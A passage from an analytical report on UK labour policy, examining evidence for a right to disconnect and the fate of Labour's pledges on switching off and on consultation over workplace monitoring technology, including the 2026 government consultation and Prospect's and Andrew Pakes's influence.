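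According to Prospect's note on the method, Opinium interviewed 4,005 UK nationals between 1 and 7 April, of whom 2,428 were workers, and weighted the results to be nationally representative. Hellard's number looks like 2,428 with two digits swapped. The 66%, 32% and 30% apply only to the remote workers among those 2,428. Across all workers, 59% supported the policy and 17% opposed it. Prospect's *More than two-thirds of Scottish workers back a 'Right to Disconnect'* (2021) reports that 26% of all workers were finding it hard to switch off.

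According to the guide, 35% of people who were new to remote work since the pandemic reported a decline in their mental health over the previous year. Among that 35%, 42% linked the decline to being unable to switch off, which is about 15% of the new remote workers (0.35 × 0.42 = 0.147).

Even the 15% figure doesn't measure how many people constant contact had harmed. Respondents were judging their own health after a year of lockdowns, when there were many other reasons to feel worse. Worse work-related mental health was reported by 35% of remote workers, compared with 30% of all workers, including remote ones. The causation may also be reversed, because anxious people may find it harder to stop thinking about work. People can also fail to switch off because of their workload or because they work at home, and limits on messages would do little about either.

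Later Ipsos polls found similar or higher support for a law, at 60% in 2022 (*6 in 10 across the UK would support a law*) and 70% in 2024 (*Right to Switch Off polling*). But in a January 2021 CIPD survey of 1,000 people in employment, only 18% said they would use such a right to stop all digital contact from their employer outside working hours, while another 48% would allow contact in specific circumstances. This favours negotiated exceptions like those in Victoria.

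### Objections from employers and lawyers

The most common worry is that a right to disconnect would restrict flexible hours. A parent who stops work to collect the children and starts again after their bedtime could lose that arrangement if the company's email shut down at six. Prospect proposes defining normal hours separately for different workers and delaying the delivery of messages, so that one person can write at nine in the evening and another can read the message the next morning. This works for most email, but less well when two people need to discuss something live.

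Employment Law Worldview also asked about customers who expect a quick reply and colleagues in other time zones. The Irish template addresses this by allowing contact with people who are on call and providing an allowance for those on standby. The employer can still have evening cover, but has to arrange and pay for it. Many professional contracts complicate this because they require staff to work nine to five plus whatever other hours the job reasonably needs, on a salary that reflects the obligation. Someone on such a contract has no obvious "outside hours" until the two sides define them. That definition is the starting point in Prospect's checklist for negotiators.

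Prospect's reply on rewards is weaker. The lawyers accepted that employers usually shouldn't discipline people for ignoring late messages, but thought employers must be free to reward those who answer. Prospect, citing the Canadian government, warned that favouring people who reply at night disadvantages workers with family responsibilities. Both points are reasonable, but they conflict. If promotions go to people who are always available, the right does little for ambitious workers. But a tribunal would struggle to tell whether an employer was rewarding availability or good work.

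Critics also thought existing law covered the problem, since employers already have health and safety duties. European working-time law sets minimum daily and weekly rest periods, but Lancaster University's *The right to disconnect* notes that it contains no specific right to switch off digitally. Prospect's own guide partly supports the critics, because it records that someone in Ireland had used ordinary working-time law to challenge an expectation of being available out of hours. Pakes replied in 2022 that home working, self-employment and freelancing had left gaps in both sets of rules. A duty to consult employees would help with home working but wouldn't obviously cover freelancers.

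The CIPD adviser wanted employers to deal with underlying causes such as heavy workloads. Prospect agreed, and told its negotiators to look for causes as well as symptoms. If the amount of work stays the same, a rule about email may just lead people to work unnoticed on their laptops.

Enforcement is the largest gap. Prospect named no penalty when it outlined the law it wanted. For workplace policies, it suggested regular reviews using staff surveys and anonymous data on email use. These reviews would show whether people were following a policy but wouldn't give an employee a remedy against a manager who ignored it.

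### Do these rights change behaviour?

A right to disconnect policy alone doesn't seem to stop work messages outside working hours. In a 2023 report, Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, found that eight in ten workers regularly received them, both in companies with a policy and in companies without one. A policy might still make people feel freer to ignore the messages.

Australia went beyond a duty to hold talks and gave employees an individual right to refuse contact unless the refusal is unreasonable. The right took effect on 26 August 2024, and a year later for small businesses. According to the broadcaster SBS, whether a refusal is unreasonable depends on factors such as the urgency and method of contact, any extra pay and the employee's seniority.

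Surveys by an Australian research centre suggest that full-time employees' unpaid overtime fell sharply, from 6.2 hours a week in 2023 to 4.1 in 2024 and 3.8 in 2025 (Shteyman, 2025, *Right to disconnect laws slashing unpaid overtime hours*). But most of that fall, 2.1 of the 2.4 hours, had happened by the 2024 survey, when the right to disconnect law was new, and part-time workers' unpaid overtime rose from 2.8 hours to 3.7 between 2024 and 2025. The centre's researcher accepted that other factors could have contributed.

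In research by the Australian HR Institute, 58% of employers believed the right had improved productivity and engagement, but only 10% had changed how they contacted staff after hours. *Why the Right to Disconnect has 'largely been a non-event'* (Doraisamy, 2026) quotes a consultant who doubted that the law could be driving much change if so few employers had changed their practice. The consultant also thought that salaried staff who feared for their jobs would hesitate to use the right. In *Australia* (2025), lawyers at the firm Baker McKenzie likewise saw limited effect after a year.

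The penalty for not replying to a message can be informal. In an early Australian case, two apprentices brought claims against a salon owner who had messaged them outside working hours. One alleged that if she hadn't replied before her next shift, the owner "would be in a bad mood and would ignore her", according to the law firm Cooper Grace Ward (2026).

For Europe, Regier compared survey answers from before and after five countries introduced their measures with answers from countries that never did. The sample was private-sector employees in jobs that can be done remotely, whether or not they worked from home.

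| Country | Measure | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| France (2017) | Firms with 50 or more staff must negotiate | Positive |
| Belgium (2018) | Firms with 50 or more staff must negotiate; 20 or more since 2023 | Positive, mainly for men |
| Spain (2018) | All firms must have a policy; negotiation encouraged | None or negative |
| Ireland (2021) | Non-binding code | None or negative |
| Portugal (2022) | Employers must refrain from contact outside hours | None or negative |

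Happiness rose by a small average of 0.20 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. That gain shrank to 0.004 when Regier averaged the results by group of countries instead of by length of exposure to the law. Life satisfaction, health and working hours did not change significantly, so the study doesn't show that people worked less.

Regier attributes the pattern to the strength of collective bargaining. France and Belgium have high bargaining coverage and can enforce what unions agree, while workers elsewhere depend more on their employer's goodwill. Portugal fits this explanation because its rule is the strictest of the five but brought no measurable gain. Timing could also explain the pattern. The Irish and Portuguese results come from a single survey round about a year after the measures began, while the clearest French gains appeared in 2020, three years after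 the law and in the first year of the pandemic.

*Are Right to Disconnect Laws Good for Companies?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that listed companies became more profitable after right-to-disconnect laws took effect. It covers 28 OECD countries, 11 of which adopted such laws before 2024. The finding weakens employers' argument that the cost of a right to disconnect must damage business, though listed companies can absorb new rules more easily than a small business such as a salon can.

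If Regier is right about bargaining, a copy of the French law could achieve less in Britain than the original does in France. Only about a quarter of UK employees have terms set by collective agreement, and Prospect was asking only for a duty to consult. Such a law would probably help most at employers like BT, where a union can hold managers to what they agreed.

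## How the demands fared in Labour's employment programme

In June 2021, a month after Prospect's fuller guide appeared, Labour published plans to give workers a right to flexible working and a right to disconnect. Its 2024 employment programme, the Plan to Make Work Pay (previously the New Deal for Working People), also promised workers a say over surveillance technology. The main law that followed, the Employment Rights Act 2025, included neither the right to disconnect nor the say over surveillance technology. In July 2026 the government was still gathering evidence on the right to disconnect and had just opened a public consultation on monitoring.

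### The right to switch off

In its 2024 plan, Labour promised a "right to switch off" so that home working would not turn people's homes into "24/7 offices". It accepted that employers sometimes need to reach their staff and that some people like to work unusual hours. Labour said it would follow models like those in Ireland and Belgium, with employers and workers drawing up policies or contract terms to suit their own workplace.

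The Irish code isn't binding, while Belgian law makes all but the smallest firms negotiate. A British code of practice would keep the promise if Ireland was the model, but would fall well short of the Belgian law.

After the election, the business department said it would consider "a range of approaches" to the right to switch off, the British Safety Council reported. On 10 October 2024, the day it introduced the Employment Rights Bill, the government said it could deliver the right without the Bill, "through a statutory Code of Practice" (UK Government, *Next Steps to Make Work Pay*, 2024). Justin Madders, then the employment rights minister, confirmed this in a written answer in December and promised a full public consultation on the code (Parallel Parliament, *Conditions of Employment*, 2024).

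A statutory code gives workers much less than most people would understand by a "right". It is official guidance that employment tribunals can take into account, but breaking it isn't an offence and doesn't by itself allow a worker to bring a claim. Someone sacked for ignoring messages at night could cite the code in an unfair dismissal case, while someone whose manager just kept sending the messages would have no grounds to sue.

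In March 2025 the press reported that the government had decided to drop even the code. Restaurant Online's *'Right to switch off' to be ditched as Government makes changes* (2025) quoted an unnamed government source who had told The Times that the right "is dead" because the government had to lower "business compliance costs". The Independent, relying on the Sunday Times, expected ministers to announce the decision within a week. It linked the change to the government's wish to restore business confidence after raising employers' national insurance contributions.

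Ministers did not confirm that they were dropping the code. On 20 March, Madders said in another written answer that the department was developing a draft code with business groups and unions and would consult on it in due course (Parallel Parliament, *Conditions of Employment*, 2025). The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that a government spokesperson also reaffirmed the commitment in the House of Lords. The anonymous source may have described a decision that ministers then reversed, or one side of an unresolved argument. Compliance costs were a weak reason for dropping a code, since a code creates no new duties, although cautious employers would probably have written policies and trained managers.

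The policy has since weakened, though no one has announced its end. In July 2026 an MP asked when the government would consult on the right to disconnect and its code, and when it would bring them in. The reply, UK Parliament's *Conditions of Employment* (2026), gave no dates and didn't mention the code, which the department had been drafting sixteen months earlier. It said that employers must be able to contact workers when they have a legitimate need, and that the government was gathering evidence "before progressing steps to ensure workers can disconnect".

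Opposition from personnel managers doesn't explain the delay. Ben Willmott, head of public policy at the CIPD, thought a code developed with employers could help, though he wanted employers to have enough flexibility to call someone in, for example, to cover for a sick colleague.

### The pledge on monitoring

Labour's promise on surveillance was more specific. In its 2024 plan, Labour said that, "at a minimum", employers wanting to introduce surveillance tools would have to go through "consultation and negotiation, with a view to agreement" with trade unions, or with elected staff representatives if there was no union. The new rule would not override existing collective agreements on surveillance.

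This combined two of Prospect's four pillars, involvement and collective bargaining, and went further than existing law on monitoring. However, "with a view to agreement" only obliges an employer to try to agree, and one that has tried and failed can still go ahead.

The wording then loosened gradually. The October 2024 paper still referred to "negotiations with trade unions and staff representatives", but listed them among reforms that would take longer and promised a public consultation on how to implement them. In September 2025 Lord Leong, answering for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2025), said it had committed to "consultation and negotiation" on monitoring, but did not mention the aim of reaching agreement.

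Lords Clement-Jones and Holmes tried to move faster by proposing amendments on AI at work during the Employment Rights Bill's report stage in the Lords (*Amendment 111ZA*). Holmes complained that the government did not want AI legislation covering all sectors. The Bill passed in December 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* lists the monitoring pledge as "not part of the ERA" (the Employment Rights Act).

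The Act may still help indirectly. The government's plans for it included a simpler route to union recognition and a right for union officials to enter workplaces to meet and recruit staff. With wider recognition, unions could negotiate technology agreements in more workplaces. But they would have to win recognition one employer at a time, and in 2023 the bargaining rights that came with statutory recognition did not cover most decisions about software.

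### The 2026 consultation on workplace monitoring

The UK Government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), subtitled "Workplace monitoring technologies", invited responses from 8 July to 30 September 2026. Any new rules would apply in England, Wales and Scotland.

The document defines workplace monitoring technologies as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers and their activities, or to make decisions based on it. The government prefers this term to "surveillance technologies" because the tools now do more than observe. Examples include GPS tracking, keystroke logging, fatigue sensors, driver-facing cameras and software that scores performance. The definition also covers algorithmic management and solely automated decisions, whether or not the software uses AI.

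The definition is broad on monitoring but leaves out a lot of AI. If an insurer bought a system that drafts letters and so needed fewer clerks, the proposals wouldn't apply as long as the system recorded nothing about the clerks. Yet in 2019 Pakes wanted employers to discuss this kind of change with their staff. The definition also seems to exclude software that sifts job applications, because applicants aren't yet workers and the document's examples of automated decisions start with people already in the job. Prospect makes a wider demand on its current policy page, *AI and tech at work*, where it calls for workers to be involved in any decision about using the technology. It also reports that 58% of workers want regulation of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

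The government set out three options. The second, a legal duty, could take a lighter or a stronger form.

| Option | What employers would have to do | What could happen if they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| A. Statutory code, with guidance | Nothing new in law; the code would expect them to inform and engage workers | A tribunal could adjust compensation by up to 25% if the worker won another claim |
| B. Legal duty, lighter form | Provide information, let workers or representatives comment, and record how they considered the comments | Undecided; suggestions include financial penalties and suspending the system |
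| B. Legal duty, stronger form | Provide set information within minimum time periods, and negotiate with a view to agreement | As above |
| C. Non-statutory guidance | Nothing new | Nothing new |

The phrase "consultation and negotiation" therefore survived, but it went from describing the minimum that Labour would do in 2024 to describing one of three options in 2026. The government states no settled preference among them, and adds that if the evidence doesn't show a clear problem, "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome". The lighter form of option B would create only a duty to consult, and options A and C would create no such duty.

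Option A has the same weakness as a code on switching off. Suppose an employer logs keystrokes without explaining why and then sacks someone over the results. If that person wins £8,000 for unfair dismissal, the tribunal could raise the award to £10,000 because the employer unreasonably ignored the code. Colleagues who were monitored the same way but kept their jobs would get nothing, and the employer could keep the software. The government accepts that the code "would not mandate worker consultation".

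Option B could be stronger or much weaker than the original pledge, depending on the details. One of the document's questions is what should happen if representatives still object after talks. The possible answers range from letting the employer proceed after discussing the concerns to requiring agreement in specified high-risk cases. Requiring agreement would give representatives a veto in those cases, which Labour never promised and which fits poorly with the document's statement that employers remain responsible for deciding what technology to adopt.

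### Who would speak for workers without a union?

In 2024, Labour proposed elected staff representatives. The consultation repeats this in its description of option B, but elsewhere suggests that "direct engagement with workers may be more appropriate" where there is no recognised union or formal representation. It also lists a possible model in which the duty would apply only where there is a recognised union. That model would leave out most of the private sector because union membership there is so low.

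Direct engagement is cheap and may work well in a firm of eight people. In a call centre with several hundred staff, it could amount to a team meeting where employees have to criticise the software in front of the manager who appraises them. Individual consent is a weak safeguard for much the same reason. Elected representatives could at least speak for others.

The duty would be harder to apply to app-based drivers and couriers. The consultation acknowledges that monitoring often affects them significantly, but says the duty would apply most straightforwardly to employees, which they typically are not. They are also scattered, which makes it harder for them to join a union or choose representatives. The consultation asks whether to extend the duty to them. If the government decides not to, the law would not cover many of the workers most closely managed by software.

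### The case for and against a duty

The government's main evidence that monitoring is spreading comes from two surveys. Managers reported that one in three UK organisations actively monitored employees' digital activity in 2025, compared with one in five employers in the ICO's 2023 research. But other estimates range from 20% to 85%, probably because they define monitoring differently. Even a precise figure wouldn't show whether a duty is needed, because an employer can monitor its staff after full negotiation or without telling them. The consultation's better questions are about what workers were told beforehand and whether they could challenge the results.

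The document lists costs for employers, which fall hardest on small firms without personnel departments, and delays that might put companies off useful technology. It also raises a practical difficulty that Prospect's guides only partly address. Redundancy consultation concerns a single event, whereas monitoring software tends to arrive through pilots and updates. A company might buy a system for timekeeping and find two years later that the supplier has added productivity scores. Requiring talks over every update would be unworkable, but a duty that applied only to the original purchase would miss the addition of those scores. One of the suggested triggers, a significant change in a system's purpose or in how managers use its results, would deal with this reasonably well.

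The TUC's *Make Work Pay*, its response of 28 September, quotes the 2024 pledge in full and argues that employers bring in monitoring without the consultation and negotiation needed to adopt it fairly and effectively. It cites Prospect's 2020 survey of 7,500 members, in which more than 70% had "no confidence" in how employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey is six years old, covers one union and measures confidence, so a minister who wants proof of a clear problem could fairly ask for newer evidence of what employers did.

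In evidence to MPs that July, the TUC (2026) had linked the case more closely to the government's own aims. It called the routine exclusion of workers a "key barrier to meaningful adoption" of technology, and argued that workers understand tasks and risks in ways that boards and technology suppliers don't. Pakes made the same argument in 2019. It may be more persuasive to a government that wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, though ministers could instead decide to avoid anything that slows the purchase of technology.

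In the consultation document, the government promises to analyse the responses and then publish its own response. It does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

### The TUC's alternative

The TUC (2024) had already drafted the kind of law it wanted, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, with a Cambridge University research centre and specialist barristers. It published the bill in April 2024, and Prospect supports it. The bill has no legal force, but it is much more definite than the government's three options.

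According to the launch statement, *UK is losing race against time to regulate AI in the workplace*, employers would have to consult unions on "high risk" and intrusive forms of AI. They would also have to assess the risks of AI at work, consult employees and workers directly, and keep a register of the AI systems they use for high-risk decisions. People affected by such a decision would have a right to a personal explanation.

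The government's approach and the TUC's bill only partly overlap. A basic keystroke logger falls within the government's definition but may not count as AI under the bill, while the bill could cover high-risk AI that doesn't monitor anyone. The government's document also leaves open the option of doing nothing, which the bill does not. Labour's 2024 pledge was stronger on one point, because it included negotiation as well as consultation, whereas the TUC's launch statement describes a duty to consult.

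### Pakes in Parliament

In three Commons debates on AI and employment, Pakes did not take up the causes he had worked on at Prospect. On 13 January 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the government's plan to expand the use of AI. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Pakes thanks Kyle for "vision and leadership" and calls the plans exciting. He asks what the department is doing to assess the UK's AI skills gap, and how growth can reach places like Peterborough. He doesn't raise consultation, unions or monitoring, though as a union official he had criticised the previous government for leaving workers out of its technology plans.

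Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Andrew Pakes contributions to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) lists only one contribution by Pakes to the debates on the Employment Rights Bill, made on 8 December 2025 and concerning zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work. Sarah Olney wanted workers to have a right to request guaranteed hours instead of a right to be offered them. Pakes asked her how this would deliver justice to a constituent whose employer turned the request down. Although Pakes didn't draw the comparison, the same objection applies to a duty to consult, under which staff can ask an employer to change a system and the employer can refuse.

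On 14 May 2026 Pakes gave a longer speech on work in the debate on the government's legislative programme. According to Parallel Parliament's *Getting Britain Working Again* (2026), he discussed apprenticeships, youth unemployment, further education and jobs in green industries, but not AI, monitoring or the right to switch off. Westminster Brief's archive lists the headings and opening lines of his speeches from June 2025 to September 2026, and none suggests a speech mainly about AI at work. He did speak on digital identity and hospitals' computer systems.

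Pakes's speeches in these debates contain no evidence that he pushed the government to keep either promise, but this does not mean he has changed his mind. Backbenchers get short speaking slots and mostly use them for their constituencies, and a governing party's MPs often press ministers in private.

### Did Pakes or Prospect shape Labour's policy?

Prospect claimed some of the credit for the right to disconnect. *Labour is right to focus on flexible work*, its response to the party's plans, says the union "has been leading the UK campaign". Mike Clancy, the general secretary, spoke for the union there, and Pakes isn't quoted. Prospect's first guide and its poll both came out before Labour's announcement, which is consistent with that claim. But Ireland's code also came out before the announcement, and it gave Labour a ready model that the party later named. Prospect had borrowed from the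 same code, so similarities between the union's proposals and Labour's may come from Ireland.

The wording on monitoring doesn't prove Prospect's influence either. Labour's "consultation and negotiation" resembles Prospect's pillars, which were published more than two years before the 2024 plan. However, "with a view to agreement" closely follows the standard language of British consultation law, including the rules on collective redundancies, and anyone drafting such a pledge might have used it. Others were also asking for similar things. The TUC wanted a legal duty to consult, IPPR called for legislation on workplace surveillance, and an all-party group of MPs proposed an Accountability for Algorithms Act with new collective rights for unions, as ITPro's *All-party group calls for better worker protections against AI* reported.

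There is better evidence that the government pays attention to Prospect. Its consultation links to a Prospect survey on surveillance software as one of its sources on how common monitoring is. In February 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that Clancy sat on the expert panel of the government's new future of work unit, according to Westminster Brief's *AI*. Both came well after Labour had made its promises, so they can't explain why it made them. Drafts of the 2021 and 2024 documents, or accounts from the people who wrote them, would be much stronger evidence of Prospect's influence. Without them, it is reasonable to say that Prospect was an early and persistent campaigner for policies that Labour adopted, and that Pakes did much of the work on its case.
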